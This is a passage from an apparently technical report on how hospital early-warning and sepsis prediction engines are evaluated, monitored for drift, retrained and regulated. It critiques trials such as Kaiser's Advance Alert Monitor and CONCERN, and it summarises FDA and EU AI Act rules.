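| Regression discontinuity | Patients just above and just below the alert threshold | The result applies only near the threshold |
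| Randomised by patient | Patients on the same ward, with alerts shown or hidden | Staff may become more watchful with everyone |
| Randomised by ward | Wards with and without alerts | Few wards, and patients who move between them |

Before-and-after studies are the easiest to run, but Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the same time may strongly distort their results. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a hospital that introduced pager alerts on two wards. Deaths fell on one ward while transfers to intensive care and emergency team calls rose, but nothing changed on the other. Studying either ward alone would therefore have been misleading.

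Counting deaths only among flagged patients can also make alerts look more effective than they are. Suppose that before launch, 50 patients cross the threshold and 10 of them (20%) die. After launch, nurses take readings more often, so 20 patients with milder illness also cross it, and one of them dies. The death rate among flagged patients is now 11 in 70, or 16%, although no lives have been saved. Counting deaths across the whole ward avoids this error.

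In a staggered rollout, hospitals still waiting for the engine show what would have happened without alerts. If the order is random, the design is called a stepped-wedge trial. The analysis must still separate the engine's effect from trends over time, because patients with alerts enter the study later, on average, than patients without them.

Randomised trials need many patients because deaths on ordinary wards are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from death rate p₁ to p₂, each group needs about:

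n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, that is 17,300 patients per group. Randomising wards instead of patients raises the number, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. The multiplier is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike patients in the same ward are. With 800 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.001, the multiplier is 1.8 and each group needs about 31,000 patients.

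### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

The best-known staggered rollout was at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals. After piloting the Advance Alert Monitor at two of them, Kaiser introduced it at the other 19 between August 2016 and February 2019 (Escobar 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*).

The model is a logistic regression that updates every hour. It raises an alert when a patient reaches an 8% risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. At that threshold, it catches 49% of events and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

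To limit alarm fatigue, Kaiser did not show the alerts to ward staff. Instead, specially trained nurses at a remote site reviewed the patient's record and then called a rapid response nurse at the hospital. The response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients. The response nurse examined the patient and contacted the doctor, who could start a rescue plan or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurses then checked that staff followed the procedure.

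The study compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert was active with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same threshold before the system was running. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Before adjustment, 17.7% of patients with alerts went to intensive care, and 20.9% of the others did.

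This is fairly strong evidence for the programme as a whole. The researchers calculated scores for both groups from the same database and counted deaths after discharge too, so moving dying patients elsewhere could not improve the result. But the rollout order was random for only the first three hospitals, and was based on practical and geographic reasons for the rest. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the rollout began, so the result relies on the statistical model's correction for trends over time. At active hospitals, each live alert added an extra score to the hourly ones, which gave patients there slightly more chances to enter the study.

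### TREWS, CHARTwatch and COMPOSER

Three other well-known systems reported fewer deaths in studies with weaker comparisons.

**TREWS** looks for sepsis. In a 2022 study of five US hospitals by Adams, Henry and colleagues, it flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients whose sepsis is obvious and easier to treat, and adjustment can account only for recorded differences.

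CHARTwatch predicts deterioration on a general medicine ward in Toronto. Verma and colleagues reported in 2024 that deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after its launch (adjusted relative risk 0.74, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). On specialist wards without the system, the adjusted relative risk was 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28). The difference between the two relative risks could easily be due to chance. Because the count excludes patients receiving palliative care, an alert that prompts an earlier move to palliative care can also lower it without saving a life.

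Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments before and after the departments began using COMPOSER, the engine that can decline to give a prediction. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (interval 0.3 to 3.5), and the share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5.0 points. If those extra treatments explained the whole benefit, they would have saved 38% of the additional patients who got them. That is hard to believe, so either COMPOSER also helped in other ways, such as earlier treatment, or something else lowered the death rate.

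### CONCERN and what nurses write down

The CONCERN engine measures how worried nurses are. Nurses who sense that something is wrong visit more often, take extra readings and add comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that colleagues rarely look at these comments. CONCERN uses boosted trees to estimate a patient's risk over the next 24 hours from such patterns, and the whole team sees the result on the patient list as a green, yellow or red icon.

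The engine is therefore designed to depend on clinicians' suspicions. It might have helped Mrs Lind. Her nurse wrote three worrying observations into two notes before anyone ordered a test, but a doctor looking at the patient list did not know about them.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the CONCERN early warning system in 74 units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). Half of the units displayed the system's icon for a year and half did not. Hospital policies on how to respond stayed the same everywhere. The trial appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

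| | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Average stay, hours | 157.9 | 172.7 | 0.914 (0.902–0.926) |

There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. The paper reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the averages and the ratio both give 8.6%.

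A 36% fall in deaths is a remarkable result from adding a coloured icon with no new response team. Even if the icon had turned yellow or red for 80% of the patients who would have died, staff would have had to save nearly half of those flagged patients to achieve it. Several features of the trial may have exaggerated the effect.

The table counts only deaths that came before any other event, because the analysis stopped following patients after sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer. It therefore left out later deaths in these patients, who are among the most likely to die. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths than expected in the CONCERN units and about 100 more transfers. Some patients who would have died on the ward may have died in intensive care instead and not been counted. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop in deaths, because nearly all the extra transferred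 patients would have had to die. A count of all deaths in hospital would show whether fewer patients died overall.

The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of these events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the CONCERN group.

Random assignment also left the groups with different numbers of intensive care units, nine in the CONCERN group and twelve in the usual-care group. This is one reason to prefer the adjusted ratio to the raw death rates.

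Finally, the confidence intervals look too narrow. Rossetti and colleagues planned to compare units but switched to comparing patients because so many patients moved between units. They state that they allowed for similarities within units, but the interval for deaths is almost exactly as wide as 446 deaths would produce if every patient were independent. With the design effect of 1.8 from the earlier example, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.83. The reduction in deaths would still be clear, but the same adjustment would leave the reduction in sepsis uncertain.

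The CONCERN trial has the strongest design of the studies described so far. Its alerts probably help patients, but how much they help will remain uncertain until other hospitals repeat the trial.

### One Epic score with two kinds of response

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score from 0 to 100 that Epic's record software updates every 15 minutes. Two US health systems set up different responses to it.

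At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who then met and worked through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients. The alerts lowered the risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

That estimate comes from a regression discontinuity analysis. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is nearly identical to one who reaches 65.0, but only the second triggers an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert. The estimate depends on patients close to the threshold, who are far fewer than 9,938, and provides little evidence about patients with much higher scores.

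The outcome also depends partly on staff decisions. If an alert has already brought the doctor to the bedside, nobody needs to call the rapid response team. Some of the 10.4 points may therefore reflect patients getting the same care without a call.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or the bedside nurse, with a score of 60 triggering a red alert. Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation of the programme in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals.

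| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw rates imply a fall of 24%, so patients in the later period seem to have been somewhat less sick.

Applying the adjusted odds to the earlier death rate gives 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. The team made about 122 more calls per 1,000. If those extra calls alone explained the drop in deaths, each life saved would have taken fewer than four of them. That seems too few, because the team often finds that patients' own doctors are already treating them. Part of the drop may come from faster calls for patients who would have had one anyway. Part may also come from changes unrelated to the alerts, since Becker's reports that the work began while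 the health system was finishing its move to Epic's record software.

The researchers attribute the benefit to the combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said it came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

### Deaths averted and patients flagged

Relative effects are hard to compare with a hospital's workload, so it helps to convert them into deaths averted per 1,000 patients. The raw CONCERN figures give:

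265 / 27,869 − 181 / 33,024 = 0.95% − 0.55% = 0.40%

That is four deaths averted per 1,000 hospital stays, or one per 250, the figure that NEJM Journal Watch gives. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care death rate gives a slightly smaller effect:

9.5 per 1,000 × (1 − 0.644) = 3.4 per 1,000

By the trial's own interval, the true figure lies between about 2.1 and 4.5.

The table does the same for Kaiser and RWJBarnabas. The Kaiser column is based on the assumption that 20% of flagged patients would otherwise have died within 30 days.

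| | Advance Alert Monitor | Epic index at RWJBarnabas | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | Flagged | Flagged | Everyone in the study |
| Deaths without the system, per 1,000 | 200 (assumed) | 231 | 9.5 |
| Deaths averted per 1,000 | 32 | 33 | 3.4 |
| Patients per death averted | 31 | 30 | 295 |

The tenfold difference between the two figures arises because CONCERN's counts every patient and Kaiser's counts only flagged patients. About 8% of the ward stays in Kaiser's study reached the alert threshold, so 32 deaths averted per 1,000 flagged patients is about 2.6 per 1,000 ward stays, close to CONCERN's 3.4.

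If these effects are real, averting one death takes only 15 hours of a response nurse's time, or half an hour for each of thirty flagged patients. The true workload is larger, since one patient can trigger several alerts and staff also need training and supervision.

### How little a better score may add

In these studies, hospitals either introduced an engine together with a response to it or compared an engine with no engine, so the results don't show whether a learned engine helps more than NEWS2 or a similar score would. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a Danish study, addresses that question by comparing four ways of predicting death within 24 hours. It uses records of 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023.

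| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees with blood tests and medical history | 0.932 |
| NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, plus age and sex | 0.908 |
| NEWS | 0.902 |
| NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |

The trees ranked patients clearly better than NEWS, but at the most favourable threshold their net benefit was equal to flagging only 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients with no extra false alarms. Few patients die on any given day, and NEWS already flags many of those who do.

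The Lancet Digital Health published a later version of the study. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) gives the results by risk group.

| Patients | Extra deaths identified by the trees, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 |
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 |

Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for unstable patients, but this doesn't quite follow. Under the British guidelines described earlier, patients with a score of 7 or more should already get an emergency assessment, so the trees would mostly identify patients whom staff should be seeing anyway. They could still help a busy team decide whom to visit first. An engine could give staff new information about patients like Mrs Lind at 16:00, who had a score of 3, but in that group the gain was less than one per 10,000.

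The study may also undervalue learned engines because it tested only the prediction of death within 24 hours. An engine that warns of sepsis or a need for intensive care a day earlier could be useful even if it hardly improves the prediction of imminent death. The researchers used statistical weighting to correct for treatments that prevented deaths, but the weighting can't account for decisions missing from the record. They compared scores on old records, so they could measure how many deaths each score identified but not whether alerts saved lives.

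### Separating the model from the response

A programme can work even when its model's predictions are mediocre. The Epic index that RWJBarnabas used ranked patients less well than NEWS in Edelson and colleagues' comparison of six scores. At Stanford, the chosen threshold had a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of only about 20% each in local validation, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

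Alerts can also be effective without a learned model. Critical Care Reviews describes a stepped-wedge trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia that used qSOFA, a three-item bedside score for breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. In 2025 Arabi and colleagues reported that deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert after adjustment, almost the same relative reduction as in Kaiser's study. The two studies differed too much in patients, outcomes and usual care for a direct comparison, but the result makes it harder to attribute Kaiser's benefit to the complexity of its model.

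Kaiser's programme averted roughly 26 deaths per 10,000 ward stays, under the assumption above. By the Danish figures, replacing NEWS with boosted trees would identify about two more deaths per 10,000, and staff could prevent only some of those. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it also suggests that a hospital without a working response team should build one before it pays for a better score.

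The model does affect whether a hospital can afford that team. Kaiser's nurses could review every alert because there was one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A model with three times as many false alarms at the same sensitivity would require many more nurses or leave them less time for each patient.

A trial could separate the two effects by randomising wards to three groups. The death rates here are invented.

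| Group | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 20.0 |
| Response team and training, with alerts from NEWS2 | 17.0 |
| The same team and training, with as many alerts from the engine | 16.5 |

Comparing the top two rows shows that the response and simple alerts together avert 3.0 deaths per 1,000, and the engine averts another 0.5. Keeping the number of alerts equal matters because otherwise the engine could appear better just by sending the team to more patients.

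Detecting the first difference would take about 32,000 patients per group by the earlier formula, before allowing for similarities among patients in the same ward. Detecting the second would take about a million, and no single health system is likely to run a trial that large.

A hospital can test whether the engine leads a response team to patients who need care they aren't already getting. This takes far fewer patients than testing whether either score saves lives. Each week, the hospital uses either NEWS2 or the engine, picked at random, to choose patients for the same team. It then counts how many of the team's visits lead to a new treatment, test or transfer that independent reviewers consider necessary. The hospital should also track patients who never trigger an alert. Escobar's study did so because attention to flagged patients could leave less time for everyone else on the ward.

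## Running the engine after launch

An engine that helps patients at first can stop working well within a few years, because patients, laboratories and record software all change. A hospital therefore needs a plan that covers the engine from its first live test until the hospital switches it off.

| Stage | What staff see | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Nothing | Data feed, number of alerts, accuracy on live data |
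| Staged release | Alerts on one or two wards | Response times, workload, missed events |
| Routine use | Alerts on every ward the engine covers | Inputs and alerts daily, accuracy every few months |
| Retraining | Alerts from the old version while the new one runs silently | Both versions on the same patients |
| Withdrawal | An existing score such as NEWS2 | Deaths and transfers after the shutdown |

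Hospitals have few examples to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review published in July 2026, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. It also cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials.

### Silent mode and limits agreed beforehand

In silent mode, the engine scores live patients but staff can't see the results. The model for infants with a swollen kidney, mentioned earlier, had an AUROC of 0.90 before its silent run and 0.50 during it, no better than guessing. According to *The silent trial*, the live patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two separate sets of silent data.

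*DEPLOYR* (2023) describes software for running models inside a live record system. It notes that a silent run can also expose the mistake, described earlier, of choosing patients by facts that emerge only after the prediction.

The hospital should write down its limits for launch before the silent run starts. A team that has spent a year on an engine will otherwise be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. These limits are invented, for an engine covering wards like Mrs Lind's:

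| Measure | Limit for launch |
|---|---|
| Patients with an up-to-date score | At least 98% |
| Share of patients without a creatinine result | Within 3 percentage points of the training data |
| New alerts on a 30-bed ward | No more than 3 a day |
| Sensitivity | At least 50%, even at the low end of the margin of error |
| Observed/expected ratio | Between 0.8 and 1.25 |

The sensitivity limit determines how long the run must last. By the earlier formula, measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 points takes about 92 events. The University of Michigan, with 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, would collect them in just over a week, but a hospital with ten cases a month would need about nine months.

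*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with monthly results. The run covered 1,052 admissions, or about 175 a month. That monthly number suited a model that predicts length of stay, because every admission has a length of stay to measure. For a model predicting an event that happens to 4% of patients, each monthly report would have covered about seven events.

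A silent run can't show how staff will respond, so the next step is to release the alerts on one or two wards. This limits the harm from faults such as alerts that go to a nurse whose shift has ended. If the hospital then adds the remaining wards in random order, it can also make the staggered comparison described in the previous section.

### What to check daily and what takes months

Suppose the engine scores Mrs Lind at 17:00. Within minutes, the hospital can check whether her latest pulse arrived, the engine produced a score and it sent an alert. It takes longer to find out whether the score was right. The 12-hour horizon ends at 05:00, the Adult Sepsis Event label depends on several days of antibiotics, and coders add the billing diagnosis after she goes home. The hospital then has to wait for enough other patients to have events before it can judge the engine's accuracy.

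| When | Measure | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Patients without a score, missing or old inputs | A broken feed, a renamed test |
| Daily | Spread of scores | Changed units, a new kind of patient |
| Daily | Number of alerts, time until staff respond | Too many alerts, fatigue |
| After weeks | Positive predictive value | More false alarms |
| After months | Sensitivity and calibration, overall and by group | Gradual loss of accuracy |

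The daily measures catch sudden faults but can miss slow ones. At Michigan, about 51 patients a day crossed the threshold. If these patients arrive independently, the daily number would almost always fall between about 30 and 72, so a doubling would stand out at once. But if sensitivity fell from 60% to 50% and nothing else changed, the number would drop by only about one a day, because most flagged patients don't have sepsis.

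For the slower measures, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) proposes "prequential" testing. The engine predicts each outcome before anyone knows it, and the hospital adds the result to a running calibration check as soon as it is known. When the paper appeared, nobody had applied the method to medical prediction models.

Limits are useful here too, because they make it harder to explain away a bad result. *SMART*, a template for documenting medical AI, includes an example plan that checks calibration and each group's AUROC every quarter. Under this plan, the hospital must revalidate the model if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the event shifts by more than 10%. Such limits need to suit the hospital's size. If the 10% is a relative change, a hospital that expects 100 cases a quarter would exceed it by chance about a third of the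 time, while one that expects 1,000 would almost never do so.

### Where drift comes from

Drift is a change over time in patients, practice or data feeds that alters an engine's performance. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding habits and laboratory equipment among its causes, and warns that most medical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

**New patients.** In spring 2020, US hospitals cancelled planned operations and admitted many people with COVID-19. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that Epic's sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by more than 40% while the number of patients fell by about a third, so alerts per patient roughly doubled. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020. Many of the alerts may have been correct, since severe COVID-19 can meet the definition of sepsis. But staff already knew why these patients were ill, and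 antibiotics don't treat viral infections.

**Changed data feeds.** Suppose a laboratory buys a new analyser and gives its creatinine results a new code. If nobody links that code to the engine, creatinine disappears from every patient's history. The engine keeps producing scores, but they no longer reflect Mrs Lind's rise from 88 to 121 µmol/L. A change of units is just as dangerous. Her 121 µmol/L equals 1.37 mg/dL. An engine that reads 1.37 as µmol/L would treat a sign of kidney trouble as an extremely low result. A daily check of each input's median and share of missing values would catch both faults.

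**Device updates.** New pulse oximeters can create a mismatch with the training data, as described earlier, and so can a software update that changes how a watch calculates resting heart rate. If the average resting heart rate across all wearers falls by three beats per minute on the same night, the update is almost certainly the cause. The context history should therefore record the software version as well as the device.

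### Old versions that stay in use

By the count given earlier, more organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model than its second in August 2025, three years after the second was released. That count doesn't show how many hospitals were run by the organisations using the first version.

The four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* switched to the new version between August 2023 and November 2024, and each began collecting data as soon as it switched. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one. A hospital that delays the switch therefore has to check roughly twice as many patients in the meantime to find the same number of cases.

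To upgrade, each hospital has to retune the new version, choose a threshold and test it. The four health systems compared the versions by letting the new one send alerts while the old one ran silently. Silencing both would have been fairer, but staff depended on the alerts. The comparison may have favoured the new version because, as noted earlier, an engine's alerts can help make its predictions correct. A hospital can check for this by also comparing the two before the switch, when only the old version sends alerts.

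### How an engine spoils its own evidence

An alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, so the event never appears in the patient's record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would have an event without the engine. The engine flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 30 events, so the records show 70 events instead of 100.

| | Without the effect of alerts | In the record |
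|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 60 | 30 |
| Events among other patients | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |

The engine is as accurate as before, but a hospital that trusted the right-hand column might switch it off.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) uses a published model to simulate how treating flagged patients affects measured performance. It changes the data as if staff had treated more of the flagged patients and some of the treatments had worked. As treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the predictions stayed the same. In another simulation, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and measured positive predictive value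 by about 65%.

Retraining on such a record makes the problem worse. If the 200 flagged patients all had falling blood pressure and rising lactate, the new version would learn to associate these signs with a 15% risk instead of 30%. A hospital that alerts at 20% would then stop flagging such patients. Staff would lose the prompt to treat them early, and the 30 events that early treatment had prevented would return. The next retraining would restore the 30% estimate. Ordinary treatment distorts the original labels in a similar way, but here each new version changes the data used to train the next.

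### When harm makes an engine look accurate

An engine's predictions can also come true because staff acted on them. Suppose an engine predicts the risk of death for patients being considered for intensive care, all of whom have been admitted until now. It correctly gives 100 frail patients a 60% risk and 100 others a 20% risk. Doctors then decide that intensive care is futile for the frail patients and stop offering it to them.

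| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 frail patients | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths among the 100 others | 20 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

An engine's AUROC can improve after launch even when its use leads to more deaths. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues set out the mathematical conditions under which this can happen in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023, published in a journal in 2025). They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch hasn't changed the outcomes it predicts, so it has been useless for the decision it was meant to guide.

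In the example, a calibration check would reveal a change, because the engine predicted 60 deaths among the frail patients and 90 occurred. If the team treated this as ordinary drift, it might recalibrate the risk to 90%. The engine would then be accurate again, but doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment.

The danger is greatest when a high risk score leads to less care. Most deterioration alerts are meant to prompt more care, which tends to make the engine look less accurate than it is. But the same score can lead to more care for some patients and less for others if some doctors respond with treatment and others by discussing whether to stop it.

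### Ways to recover the evidence

| Remedy | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log every alert and the action after it | Shows whom staff treated, and when | Can't show what would have happened without the alert |
| Withhold some alerts at random | Measures accuracy and benefit directly | Some patients may get worse care |
| Correct the results with an estimated treatment effect | Every patient keeps the alerts | Depends on the estimate |
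| Track deaths and transfers | Measures what matters to patients | Many other things affect them |
| Add treatment to the model as an input | Simple | The model may learn that treatment signals danger |

Logging comes first because most of the other remedies depend on it. For each alert, the hospital should store the engine's version, the inputs, the threshold, who received the alert and what they did.

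Ansari and colleagues propose the third remedy. It starts by estimating how much the engine changed the event rate:

effect = (treatment effect × share treated after launch) − (treatment effect × share treated before)

In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points and the share treated rose from 10% to 25%. The effect is (−0.20 × 0.25) − (−0.20 × 0.10) = −0.03, or 30 fewer events per 1,000. The corrected measures are:

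positive predictive value = observed value − effect / share flagged = 0.15 + 0.03 / 0.20 = 30%

sensitivity = 1 − unflagged event rate / (observed event rate − effect) = 1 − 0.04 / (0.07 + 0.03) = 60%

Here the unflagged event rate is the 40 events among patients without an alert, divided by all 1,000 patients. Both results match the true values. But if the team had estimated the treatment effect at 10 points instead of 20, the corrected sensitivity would have been 53%. Estimating that effect from records is difficult because staff treat the sickest patients most. The method also allows only one prediction per patient and assumes that the engine influences staff only through alerts, so it doesn't yet work for an engine that updates every 15 minutes or shows its score on the patient list.

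Random withholding needs fewer assumptions. If Michigan withheld alerts for one flagged patient in 20, it would have about 930 such patients in a year, enough to measure positive predictive value to within about 2 percentage points. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on an engine, patients without alerts may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of care. If alerts averted 32 deaths per 1,000 flagged patients, the estimate given earlier for Kaiser's programme, withholding them from 930 patients would lead to about 30 more deaths.

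The objection to randomly withholding alerts is much weaker before anyone has shown that they help, because the hospital doesn't yet know which group is better off and the withholding is simply a trial. Once the alerts are known to help, the hospital could randomly withhold them only from patients just above the alert threshold, who would probably be harmed least. That would still show whether the threshold is right, but not how the engine performs in the sickest patients.

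### Retraining and withdrawal

If the engine's performance declines, the hospital should find the cause before retraining it. A broken data feed should be repaired first, because a model retrained on faulty data will depend on the fault. If the engine still ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough, provided that the alerts haven't caused the mismatch. A retrained version should run in silent mode again, and the hospital should keep the old one ready in case it has to switch back.

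Some failures, such as the loss of all laboratory results, call for an immediate pause, and staff then need to know that the alerts are off. A permanent shutdown makes sense if the engine no longer finds patients whom staff would otherwise miss, or if the response team can't keep up with the alerts. The hospital should keep counting deaths and transfers for some months afterward, because any that the alerts had been preventing will start to occur again.

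### The rules in the United States

US law exempts software for clinicians from medical-device regulation only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a clinician's judgement without directing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

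The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but its examples closely match the engines described here.

| Software for clinicians | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Raises an alarm for sepsis from a patient's record | Device |
| Warns of deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |
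| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings | Device |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No plan to enforce the device rules |
| Suggests follow-up for lung disease from age and average daily steps | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |

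The time available to the clinician matters most for ward alerts. The FDA reasons that someone facing an urgent decision probably won't have time to check the software's reasoning, and that people rely too heavily on automated advice under pressure. An engine that warns of Mrs Lind's sepsis would therefore be a device even if it explained every prediction. A hand-written rule that raises the same alarm would seem to be a device too, because none of this depends on machine learning. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers is also a device.

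On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared TREWS, the sepsis system discussed earlier, for sale by Bayesian Health. The clearance letter, *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), puts it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The device is not for monitoring how patients respond to sepsis treatment. This type of clearance requires a comparable earlier device, so TREWS can't have been the first of its kind in every sense, although CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes it as a first.

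A manufacturer that wants to retrain a device can ask for approval of the changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. For a sepsis engine, the plan should also explain how the tests will account for events that earlier alerts prevented. Otherwise, the manufacturer could release a version that has learned not to flag treatable patients.

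The rules for monitoring are less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an analysis in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had a plan for monitoring after launch. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on risk assessment and monitoring for generative models.

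RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a law covering models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb argues that regulators should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Such a law would need to require monitoring, because home-built engines are as prone to drift as commercial ones.

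### The rules in the European Union

Two sets of EU rules apply to these engines. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and covers software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess.

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates:

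| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A sepsis engine that is itself a medical device falls in the second row, even if it is only software. The earlier date may apply to an engine that sorts patients as they arrive at an emergency department, because the AI Act lists emergency triage among its standalone uses.

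The overlap between the two laws may shrink. The amendment lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Until lawmakers adopt such a change, manufacturers have to prepare for both laws.

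The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, so that it covers organisations that use high-risk AI, such as hospitals. They may rely on it only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A hospital could use this provision for the checks on patient groups described earlier, for example to find out whether its engine misses more sepsis in one ethnic group.
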